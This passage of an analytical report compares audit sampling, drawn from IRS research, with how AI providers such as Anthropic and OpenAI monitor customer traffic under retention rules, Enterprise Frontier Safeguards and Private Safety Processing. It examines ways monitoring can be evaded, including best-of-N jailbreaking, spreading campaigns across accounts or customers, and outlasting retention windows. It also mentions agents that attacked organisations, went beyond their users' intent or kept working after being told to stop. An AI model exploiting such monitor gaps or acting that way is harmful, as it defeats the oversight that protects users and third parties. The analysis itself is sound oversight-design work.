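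The programme's samples have shrunk from 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 14,000 a year in the early 2010s and 4,000 for 2021, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Only 1,500 of the 4,000 were a random sample of all taxpayers, equal to about 0.3% of the individual audits for that year.

Even careful examiners miss things. The IRS compares examiners who check similar returns and estimates what the best of them would have found in every case. This adjustment raised its estimate of tax lost to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, but it can't account for cheating that every examiner misses. GAO reports that in a pilot with returns above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different problems from those the usual examiners found. An AI provider could likewise have two reviewers read some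 of the same tasks, with a specialist as one of the two for its largest customers' work.

The research audits cover individuals, and the IRS acknowledges that it lacks the data to estimate corporate underpayment fully. It audits the largest companies most often, but it has no comparable random sample of companies to show what those audits miss.

Random selection can also look like targeting. Steuerle's *Improving the IRS National Research Program* discusses the suspicion that arose when the programme audited two former FBI officials whom President Trump had often criticised. An AI provider that randomly reviews a competitor's traffic may need to prove that the choice was random.

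### Choosing audits that do both jobs

Targeted audits recover more money than random ones but, like card investigators' checks, give a biased picture of the whole population. The IRS has traditionally kept the two kinds of audit separate and left targeted audits out of its estimate of the tax gap. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both find cheating and measure it.

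They treated the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of machines must choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying others to learn what they pay. Here, each tax return is a machine and the payout is the extra tax an audit finds. The IRS can audit each return only once, but it can see what the taxpayer reported, and a model can use the results of earlier audits to predict the payout from similar returns. The IRS has to choose audits that find as much unpaid tax as possible and also let it estimate the average across all returns, including those it didn't audit.

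The researchers tested the methods on the research audits from 2006 to 2014, about 14,000 a year. The IRS had audited all of these returns, so the researchers knew what auditing any of them would find. Each year, a method could choose 600 of about 11,000 returns, using 500 pieces of information from each. It received the results a year late. In the first two years, every method chose at random to give the model data to learn from. The researchers repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

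They compared four main approaches:

- Greedy selection audits the 600 returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax.
- Epsilon-greedy selection chooses a fixed share at random, such as 10%, and the rest greedily.
- Optimistic selection gives extra weight to returns whose unpaid tax the model is unsure about.
- Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' own method, audits some top-ranked returns and draws the others at random, favouring higher predictions.

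Adaptive Bin Sampling gives every return a known chance of an audit. In the settings reported below, the 480 returns with the highest predictions are certain to get one. The method sorts the others into groups with similar predictions and gives riskier groups a larger share of the remaining 120 audits, with a minimum for every group. It then picks returns at random within each group. A return's chance of selection is

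p = m × π / N

where m is the number of audits left, π is the group's share of them and N is the number of returns in the group. For example, if a group of 3,000 returns gets 20% of the 120 audits, each return has a 0.8% chance. Horvitz-Thompson weighting then counts each audited return from that group as 125, and each of the 480 certain ones as one.

### What the experiment found

The table shows the unpaid tax each method found over the nine years. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many runs, and typical error is how far off a single year's estimate tends to be. An audit counts as empty if it found less than $200.

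| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Typical error | Empty audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 20.9% | 38.6% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, tuned for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
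| Adaptive Bin Sampling, tuned for accuracy | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

Greedy selection found the most money, although the differences among the targeted methods could be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues think it did well partly because its predictions were imperfect, so it audited many ordinary returns by mistake and learned from them. They warn that these mistaken audits may not be enough in a larger population. Greedy selection's estimate of average unpaid tax was off by 16%.

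Making 10% of the audits random reduced that bias by almost two thirds and cost about 5% of the revenue. Making 20% random cost 11%, and 40% cost 24%. But 10% was only 60 audits a year, too few for a good estimate without a model. Adaptive Bin Sampling was more accurate than those 60 audits alone and found about as much money.

Henderson and colleagues prefer Adaptive Bin Sampling because its estimate is unbiased in theory, which they consider necessary for many public agencies. An AI provider might instead prefer to combine 10% random audits with a model. This gave the smallest typical error, even smaller than auditing entirely at random, because the model reused results from earlier years. But the researchers could measure its bias only because they knew the answer for every return, and a provider wouldn't know the answer for every task. A model that relies on old results may also be slow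 to reflect a new kind of misuse. The provider could use the model for its monthly figures and regularly check them against a weighted estimate from tasks with known chances of review.

Optimistic selection audited more people with high incomes than greedy selection did, but it didn't find more money. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, so the method kept selecting those people. An AI provider that sends reviewers wherever its model is least certain could, for the same reason, end up reviewing the traffic of its largest and most unusual customers, whether or not those customers do more harm.

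When the researchers trained the model on random audits alone, it found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less than when they trained it on both random and targeted audits. A provider should therefore train its screening on both kinds of review, but record which reviews were targeted and which were random.

### The IRS's redesigned sample

The IRS has since moved closer to a combined approach. In a pilot that began with tax year 2019, it used models to score returns for two samples. In the first, every return had a chance of selection, and the IRS grouped returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error. For the second, it picked returns whose filers likely owed much more tax than they had reported. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was using their results and related research to improve audit selection, though it would not directly use any model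 from the study.

It's too early to tell how well the redesign works. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the tax gap estimate less certain. By August 2025 the agency had documented how its models worked but had paused developing a process to validate them. Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that an update of the estimate due in fall 2025 was late. In June 2026, GAO was still urging the IRS, in *Priority Open Recommendations*, to evaluate its models for choosing high-income returns.

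### How many reviews should be random

A provider that relies only on past findings can keep reviewing the same customers. Suppose two large customers have the same rate of harm, and the provider divides each month's reviews by what reviewers found the month before. If reviewers happen to find two harmful tasks from one customer and none from the other, the first customer gets all of the next month's reviews. Reviewers then keep finding harm there, and the other customer's share stays at zero because nobody reads its tasks. Relying on past alerts has the same weakness, since a classifier trained on known misuse may give a new kind of misuse a low score.

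Random reviews prevent this, but an AI provider gives up relatively more by using them than the IRS does. A random audit in the experiment found about 29% as much money as a greedy one. In the earlier screening example, 1,000 reviews of alerts found about nine harmful tasks, while 1,000 random reviews found 0.1. If the provider makes 10% of its reviews random, it finds almost 10% fewer harmful tasks, or about one fewer a day.

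The benefit depends on the number of random reviews, not their percentage. The table uses the rule of three to show how many the provider needs for a 95% chance of reading at least one example of a misuse it didn't predict.

| Unpredicted misuse as a share of tasks | Random reviews needed | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300 days |

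For the hypothetical provider, 10% seems a reasonable starting point, because it would probably reveal misuse involving 1,000 tasks a day within a month. A provider with ten times as many reviewers could get the same protection from 1%. Neither would quickly notice misuse involving 100 of a million daily tasks, so both would need better screening for harm that rare.

The study doesn't show what percentage an AI provider should use. About half of the returns in its data had errors of at least $200, whereas harmful tasks may be one in 10,000. It allowed audits of about 5% of the returns each year, while the provider audits 0.1% of tasks. The taxpayers in the data also couldn't react to the new methods, but someone misusing a model can change accounts or tactics.

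Henderson and colleagues also left out deterrence, which may be worth more than the money an audit recovers. *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns* (Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each dollar spent on audits brings in $3 directly and $5 to $20 through better compliance by other taxpayers. Nobody knows whether AI customers would respond as strongly, but the estimate strengthens the case for occasionally reviewing even tiny accounts.

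For its random reviews, the provider could draw fewer tasks from each repeated workflow and more from small customers, as long as it records each task's chance of selection at the time. Trying to reconstruct those chances later can fail. When Henderson and colleagues tried this for another selection method, using census data, about 75% of the chances came out as zero even after 1,000 simulated runs for each year.

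## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the move to customer-held records

Reviewers can draw a random sample or return to an old alert only if someone has kept the prompts and responses. Many business customers have zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, which leave the provider with no records to review. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that its most capable models needed closer monitoring than these agreements allowed, and it began requiring 30 days' storage of all traffic to those models. Many customers objected, and by late November Anthropic was letting some of them hold the records themselves.

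### What the rule required

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology. Any business can buy Fable, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's help page *Covered Models* lists both, along with the later 5.1 and 5.2 versions.

Anthropic keeps records for at least 30 days, and for longer during a safety investigation or when the law requires it. Its general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

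Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations, so the rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. It overrode those agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out, although customers could keep ZDR for older models. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains how a customer can allow storage in one workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep ZDR in the others. Requests to the new models from a workspace without storage return an error.

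By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic also published a technical white paper on the threats to the stored data and the privacy controls around it.

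The rule applied on every cloud platform, but Anthropic doesn't hold all the records. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Claude through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock customers who want Fable 5 must let AWS keep their prompts and responses for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them. AWS doesn't pass the content to Anthropic, and records from Google's platform likewise stay with Google. Distribution partners brought in about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, so much of the traffic that the rule preserves is probably unavailable to Anthropic's reviewers.

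Anthropic had been working on this for months. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic wrote that on March 29 staff finished an internal report about how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. On May 5 it announced a major project to change its practices for "certain future models".

### Why Anthropic wanted to compare requests

Anthropic's main argument is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. It also mentions state espionage and data extortion, where each step can look like ordinary work. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked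 roughly 50 organisations, handing tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials from one session to the next.

A provider could try to catch such attacks by storing only the classifier's scores and deleting the text, but whether that works depends on the customer's size. Suppose an attacker sends 300 versions of a blocked prompt in a day, and screening flags 10% of them but only 1% of harmless tasks. In a small account that normally sends 20 tasks a day, the 30 flags from the attack would be obvious from the scores alone. They would be hard to notice at one of the invented provider's large customers, which sends 80,000 tasks a day, because its harmless tasks already produce about 800 flags, and that number varies by about 28 from day to day by chance alone.

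Software with access to the stored text can detect that 300 requests are nearly the same. It still has to tell them apart from the customer's ordinary workflows, which also repeat the same instructions all day. But the example suggests that stored text is most useful for monitoring large customers, who are also the most likely to have negotiated zero data retention (ZDR).

The argument for exactly 30 days is weaker. The Stack's *new anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as writing that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". That supports keeping records for about a week. A longer window catches slower campaigns and gives investigators more time to review an alert, but an attacker who waits two months between steps can still evade a 30-day window.

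### Refusals and commercial cost

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, though nobody has published a count. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them.

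A promise not to train on the data didn't solve these customers' problem. A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and update its contracts with them. Stored records can also leak, or a court can demand them. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said its ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

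The retention rule, a safety measure, also made one kind of outside evaluation of Fable 5 harder. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and keeps some of them private so that AI companies can't train models on them. It requires a zero-data-retention agreement with every provider whose models it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, but said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

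Anthropic said in a report that it expected customers used to zero retention to dislike the rule, and warned that it could lose business unless competitors adopted a similar one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to August 14. Competitors didn't adopt one. Five days after the report, OpenAI previewed a system for spotting misuse across requests while keeping zero retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The next day, Douglas confirmed that Anthropic would let customers hold the records. Anthropic had already been working on this with more than 100 customers, so it can't have been only a response to OpenAI.

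It's hard to tell how much revenue the rule cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. With first-half revenue of $16.28 billion, this implies growth of almost 150% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic discusses Fable's retention problems in the S-1, but also attributes the slower growth to unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and possibly the season.

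Anthropic also withdrew both models on June 12, three days after the rule took effect, and restored Fable 5 on July 1 (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*). Fable 5 was therefore on sale for the whole third quarter, but some customers may have switched to other models while it was unavailable. No public figure separates the cost of the rule from the effects of these other causes.

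### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. Real-time screening still checks each request separately. The prompt and response then go into storage that the customer controls, such as an Amazon S3 account. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer, Pogorelec reports. The customer decides who can open the records, logs each access, and can encrypt everything with its own keys.

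Automated systems then scan a rolling window of these records for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities, signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. Anthropic runs this analysis for customers who buy from it directly. On Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs it, and the data stay in that company's environment.

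When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the report from its storage or through an API and can feed it into the system that handles its other security alerts. The team can then open the original records and decide what to do.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the software has to decrypt the records to analyse them, so EFS restricts what Anthropic's staff can see but not what its systems can read. It adds that Anthropic hadn't explained how its software would read data that the company says it can't see. At that stage, Anthropic also hadn't published an independent audit of the design or its specific criteria for what counts as unsafe.

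Customers can choose any of three parts of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS): storage in their own cloud account, their own encryption keys, and fully automated review, so nobody at Anthropic reads their records. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, none changes the model's behaviour, its price or the customer's rate limits. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

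Storage should be a small expense. If a large customer sent 80,000 tasks a day, each as long as one of the 220,000-token biology runs, 30 days of text would come to about two terabytes. Staff to investigate the Safety Cases will cost far more.

The table compares EFS, with all three parts switched on, with the other arrangements for Fable.

| Arrangement | Who keeps prompts and responses | Can software compare past requests? | Who can review flagged records |
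|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| 30-day rule, bought through Bedrock | AWS | Yes | AWS staff |
| Temporary ZDR | Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners | No | Nobody at the provider |
| EFS | The customer | Yes | The customer's staff |

### Temporary zero retention and the public beta

EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 in the meantime and later added 5.2. The exception covers customers' own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude can also offer it to eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic's help page offers the exception only for the Fable models, although some headlines suggested that it included Mythos. Real-time screening and the usage policy still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the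 exception, including for misuse.

This left a gap in monitoring. Anthropic had argued that checking each request separately and then discarding it wasn't enough for models this capable, yet it accepted that approach for customers it judged eligible for about twelve weeks, from September 1 until the public beta of EFS in late November. It may have thought that vetted companies' internal work posed little risk, but vetting doesn't prevent the use of stolen credentials, which Anthropic had given as a reason for storing records.

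Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that customers could now keep the records themselves. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, described the release as a public beta. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, including the version sold through AWS, as well as Bedrock and Google Cloud. Microsoft's Foundry is due to follow. Customers have to apply, and Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that applying doesn't guarantee access. Fable users without access remain under the 30-day rule.

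### When a customer investigates itself

Customers mostly accepted that a person should check the flags, but many wanted that person to be one of their own staff. A bank or a law firm already has people who are cleared to read confidential material and know what the company's agents are supposed to be doing. The security-testing customer in the earlier example could quickly check whether a target's owner had agreed to a test, while the provider's reviewers would have to ask.

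EFS also gives the customer much of the review work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer is now responsible for staffing the alert queue. In the earlier example, two stages of screening turned a million tasks into about 580 alerts. If alerts are spread evenly across the traffic, a customer with 80,000 tasks a day would get about 46 alerts daily, six or seven of them for harmful tasks. A customer with 20 tasks a day would get one alert about every three months. Human review would grow with a customer's traffic without using up the provider's budget. This works only if the flags are reasonably accurate, and Anthropic hasn't published their false positive rate.

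The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim or wants to fix the problem, such as when a thief is using its key or one of its agents has broken into a database. The customer has less reason to act if stopping the activity would interrupt a profitable product, or if only outsiders are harmed. If the customer's managers are themselves misusing the model, they learn from a Safety Case that the software has detected the misuse.

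Anthropic partly addresses this by checking organisations before giving them access, and real-time screening can still block individual requests. A banking group that helped design EFS said its members had worked out with Anthropic "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", so there may be exceptions to the ban on outside readers. Anthropic hasn't published those conditions. It also hasn't said whether it learns that a Safety Case exists, whether customers must report what they find, or what happens if they ignore one.

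Without that information, Anthropic may not know how well its own monitoring works. If a customer finds that 40 of its 46 daily alerts were false and doesn't report this, Anthropic can't correct the software. Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic won't use the records to train its models or classifiers. This protects customers' secrets, but Anthropic would then have to train the classifiers on other traffic. The Reflection AI probe had very different false positive rates on different kinds of work, which suggests that classifiers trained this way could perform worse on these customers' tasks.

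Customers who read only the Safety Cases also don't learn what the software missed. They could review a random sample of their own tasks too, but Anthropic has not announced that it will require this.

### Comparing records from different customers

Anthropic designed EFS to find patterns across sessions and accounts. It hasn't made clear whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers, whose records sit in separate stores under separate keys.

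Suppose an attacker spreads 200 related tasks evenly over ten customers' accounts, and the software raises an alert when it finds 50 related tasks. The software would detect the campaign if it searched all the records together, but not if it searched each customer's store separately, because each store would hold only 20 of the tasks. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic used this tactic on a much larger scale.

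Even before EFS, Anthropic couldn't pool all of its customers' traffic, because under the 30-day rule AWS and Google kept the records from their own platforms. EFS divides the records further, from a few large stores to one for each customer that joins.

Anthropic can recover some of what is lost. Once it knows about a campaign, it can update the software to look for the same pattern in every customer's records, but somebody has to discover the campaign first. Peer comparison, like that used on hospitals, needs only the share of each customer's tasks in each category, so the text could stay with the customer, though even these figures might reveal something about the customer's business. Willing advises buyers to ask whether a provider keeps metadata and safety signals as well as prompts. A customer that refuses to share even these would be very hard to compare with others.

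Anthropic also plans to automate the investigation of attacks across many users. It aims to do this by January 1, 2027, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If software could carry out a whole investigation, it might follow a campaign from one customer's records to another's without anyone reading them. But both customers would have to allow it, as would the cloud companies that run the safeguards on Bedrock and Google.

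### Whether the largest customers get the least outside review

EFS is for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it hard to let Anthropic hold their data. Anthropic hasn't published a minimum size, and its announcement includes support from start-ups such as Factory, which sells coding agents. But the companies it consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider globally important. Large companies are also more likely to do regulated work and to have lawyers who can negotiate terms and a security team that can handle the alerts. Eligibility therefore probably favours large customers.

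Suppose all ten of the invented provider's large customers choose fully automated review. The provider's 1,000 daily human reviews then all go to the small customers' 200,000 tasks, which raises the sampling rate for those tasks from one in 1,000 to one in 200. The chance that a reviewer reads at least one task from a 200-task campaign rises from 18% to 63% if the campaign runs on small accounts, but falls to zero if it runs inside a large customer's traffic. The US tax agency, by contrast, audits the largest companies most often.

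Large customers would still get full automated analysis, which is likely to catch more than a random review of one task in 1,000. But they would lose review by someone who doesn't work for them. That matters little if their own staff investigate honestly and well, but outsiders currently have no way to check whether they do.

An auditor whom both sides trust could check how the customer handles Safety Cases without giving Anthropic the records. At 46 alerts a day, a large customer would close about 1,400 cases a month. If the auditor read 300 of them at random and found no mishandling, it could rule out a mishandling rate above about 1%. The auditor could also read a random sample of tasks that the software never flagged. Banks already let outside auditors see confidential records, so the customers with the strictest privacy rules may find this easier to accept than review by Anthropic.

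## OpenAI's zero data retention and automated checks without staff access

OpenAI faced the same problem as Anthropic but kept zero data retention (ZDR) available for its most capable models. It is moving checks that span multiple requests into software that can read customers' content without giving OpenAI's staff access to it. But its contracts let OpenAI withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model, and some of its services store data even with ZDR switched on.

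### What OpenAI stores under each arrangement

OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes two kinds of stored data. Abuse monitoring logs help the company enforce its rules, and may contain prompts, responses and classifier scores. Application state is the data a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

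A customer that wants OpenAI to keep less data has to apply. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves prompts and responses out of the logs, but features can still store them. Zero data retention does the same for the logs and also overrides any request to save a response. A customer can choose either one for its whole organisation or single projects. In return, it becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires.

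Two newer arrangements are Private Safety Processing (PSP), OpenAI's system for automated checks across requests, and Safety Retention, which lets staff read flagged content.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI's safety systems can use, and where | Who may read it | How it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default logs | Prompts, responses and scores, at OpenAI | OpenAI's software and staff | Automatically |
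| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Each request as it arrives; no content in the logs | OpenAI's software, during the request | Customer applies |
| ZDR | The same, with less storage by features | OpenAI's software, during the request | Customer applies |
| ZDR with PSP | Prompts and responses, in storage the customer controls | The customer and OpenAI's software | Customer sets up the storage |
| Private Retention with PSP | Prompts and responses, encrypted, at OpenAI | OpenAI's software; staff only if the law requires it | OpenAI gives written notice |
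| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag, at OpenAI | OpenAI's software and staff | OpenAI gives written notice |

OpenAI can impose Private Retention (formerly called Eyes Off) or Safety Retention by making a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a specific customer. It needs no particular reason to require Private Retention, but it can require Safety Retention only if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Customer size is not a criterion in either rule, but OpenAI could use both to monitor one large customer more closely without changing everyone's contract.

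The written notice is fair to honest customers, who may have to warn their own clients. But a customer misusing the model also learns that OpenAI suspects something and can move the work to another account before anyone reads it.

Images of suspected child abuse are an exception to ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Private Retention. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. If a classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image so that a person can check it. US law requires the company to report such material. The exception doesn't cover text about other serious crimes.

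### What ZDR leaves out

The protection depends on which part of OpenAI's platform a customer uses. The two main interfaces for calling a model, Responses and Chat Completions, are eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). Hosted agents, file uploads, fine-tuning and the batch service (for sending many requests at once) are not eligible and may keep application state even when the customer has ZDR.

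Two customers doing the same automated work can therefore leave very different records. OpenAI keeps the saved state of a customer's hosted agents until the customer deletes it. It stores almost nothing for a customer that runs agents on its own machines and calls the model through the Responses interface, though it may hold encrypted cache data on its chips for up to 24 hours and the answers to background requests for about ten minutes.

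A company that wants OpenAI to store its data in a chosen region outside the United States, such as Japan or Canada, must first get approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. For Europe, Private Retention and Safety Retention also qualify. A company without especially sensitive data may therefore be missing from the default logs just because of where it wants its data stored. If OpenAI estimated the rate of misuse from those logs alone, it would leave out many foreign and heavily regulated customers, and the estimate could be too high or too low for them.

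### How Private Safety Processing works

Under ordinary ZDR, OpenAI's software checks each request separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced PSP on August 19 to also look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI wants to detect the kinds of attack that worried Anthropic, as well as agents that keep working after the user has told them to stop.

When a customer sends a request, the prompt and response go into encrypted storage, which the customer controls in ZDR deployments. OpenAI has also been developing a version that uses its own storage, with encryption keys that the customer controls. Software then examines related interactions and raises an alert if it detects a risk. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, such as a serious cyber risk, and use these to decide whether to act.

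The announcement doesn't define which interactions count as related. The simplest rule would group everything from one account or one agent run. Software could also group requests with similar text, which would catch an attacker who keeps changing keys. But coordination across customers is harder to detect when each customer's content is stored separately, which is a problem for both PSP and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

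*OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026) describes PSP as an agent that records interactions and analyses them across sessions once triggered. OpenAI's announcement mentions no trigger. If there is one, and it depends on a suspicious request, an attack made up only of innocent-looking requests might never set it off.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some form of memory. Gogia thinks the design is feasible but hard to verify. "Zero retention" with PSP therefore means that OpenAI doesn't keep readable content, although its software can return to content that the customer keeps.

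Private Retention is harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote in August that its staff would have no copy of the keys to content in its own storage, but its documentation allows staff to review content under Private Retention if the law requires it. This seems to imply that OpenAI either can decrypt the content in some circumstances or would need the customer's help. Which of these is true matters to a customer worried about court orders.

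### When a customer appeals

An alert can lead OpenAI to restrict or close an account even though none of its staff have read what happened. The customer can investigate using its own records and can choose to share some of them to appeal or explain legitimate work. OpenAI's *transparency and content moderation* describes a general appeals process by email or through the support team, who may reassess a decision in light of new information.

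The security tester from the earlier example could answer repeated cyber alerts by proving it has permission to test. This is a reasonable way to correct a false alarm, because the customer has the evidence and a reason to produce it.

It works less well if the customer is guilty, because the customer could share only the innocent half of a conversation or alter a record. A provider could make this harder by keeping a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but no longer matches it if anyone edits it. Adding random data to each record before computing its code would stop anyone from guessing short texts. If each code also depended on the one before, the provider could tell when a customer had left records out of the sequence it shared.

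The provider also has to decide what to do before an appeal. In the earlier screening example, only about one in seven alerts that reached people was for a harmful task, so suspending an account after every such alert would be wrong about six times in seven. Waiting for a second alert may not help much with an automated customer, because a workflow that causes one false alarm will probably cause more.

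### How OpenAI samples requests for automated review

OpenAI writes that it may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" from an interface called the Decisions API for automated safety review. It adds that the same Private Retention policy applies to the Responses interface. But its main description of Private Retention mentions no sample and could mean that OpenAI keeps everything. OpenAI doesn't give the sample's size or explain how it draws the sample in its documentation, and it refers customers to a technical white paper for more about the policy.

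The sampling method greatly affects what the sample can be used for. Suppose the invented provider keeps a random 1% of all requests, and each task counts as one request. A campaign of 200 tasks would leave two in the sample on average, and the chance of finding at least two, the minimum for any comparison, would be only 60%. Software that needs 50 related tasks to raise an alert would almost certainly miss the campaign.

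The provider could instead keep every request from a random 1% of accounts. If the campaign ran through one account, the software would have a 1% chance of having all 200 tasks, and otherwise would have none. Sampling whole accounts is better than sampling requests for studying how harm develops, but worse for estimating how common it is. For a large customer, the provider could sample complete agent runs, which keeps the order of events without storing all of the customer's traffic.

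If OpenAI also keeps all flagged content, the sample is probably most useful for measuring what the flags miss. For that, OpenAI would need to record each request's chance of being sampled.

### Private Inference

Even with ZDR, the text is in the memory of OpenAI's machines while the model is working, and someone with enough access could in principle read it. Private Inference is meant to prevent that. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a pilot with a small group of customers on November 25. OpenAI labels the feature Alpha, an early test stage, and hasn't announced a price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

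The feature relies on confidential computing, in which the model processes data inside isolated hardware, a trusted execution environment (TEE). MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains how a customer can check such a system. The chip records which software it is running and restricts what that software can do. It then produces a signed report, called an attestation, so the customer doesn't have to take the machine operator's word.

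Isolated hardware is a compromise between privacy and speed. A model can also compute directly on encrypted data, but *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that one such system produces about 0.2 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 40 minutes. Isolated hardware is far more practical, but *OpenPcc* warns that the privacy promises of Google's version are hard to verify because the system is closed. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the network operators and the abuse monitoring.

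Private Inference hides prompts and responses from OpenAI, but OpenAI presumably still needs to know which account sent a request, when it arrived and how many tokens to bill. If the customer also uses PSP, OpenAI gets the category and severity of any alerts. Because OpenAI can't read the content, screening would also have to run inside the isolated hardware. A small probe like Reflection AI's should fit there easily, since it uses the model's own activations. A larger second model would need its own isolated hardware, which could be a problem while capacity is scarce and OpenAI is still expanding its supply for a wider release.

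An attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program detects harm well. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of such systems.

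## One customer with many users, one operator with many accounts

One account can send requests for thousands of people who don't know each other, and one company can hide its activity by spreading it across thousands of accounts. A provider that divides reviews only by account, an obvious unit because providers bill by account, will treat the first as a single large customer and the second as many small ones.

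### What a provider sees of a coding platform

Coding platforms such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot stand between the provider and many programmers. When a programmer asks Cursor to fix a bug, Cursor's servers build the final prompt and send it to the model. The provider knows that the request came from Cursor, but it can't tell which programmer made it unless Cursor adds an identifying label.

The provider often has little stored text to review. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* describes zero data retention (ZDR) agreements with all its providers for users who turn on Privacy Mode, though a provider may store content that sets off its abuse detectors. GitHub has ZDR agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that cover most Copilot features. GitHub also uses Claude hosted by Amazon, Google and Anthropic, so one programmer's requests may be spread over several companies.

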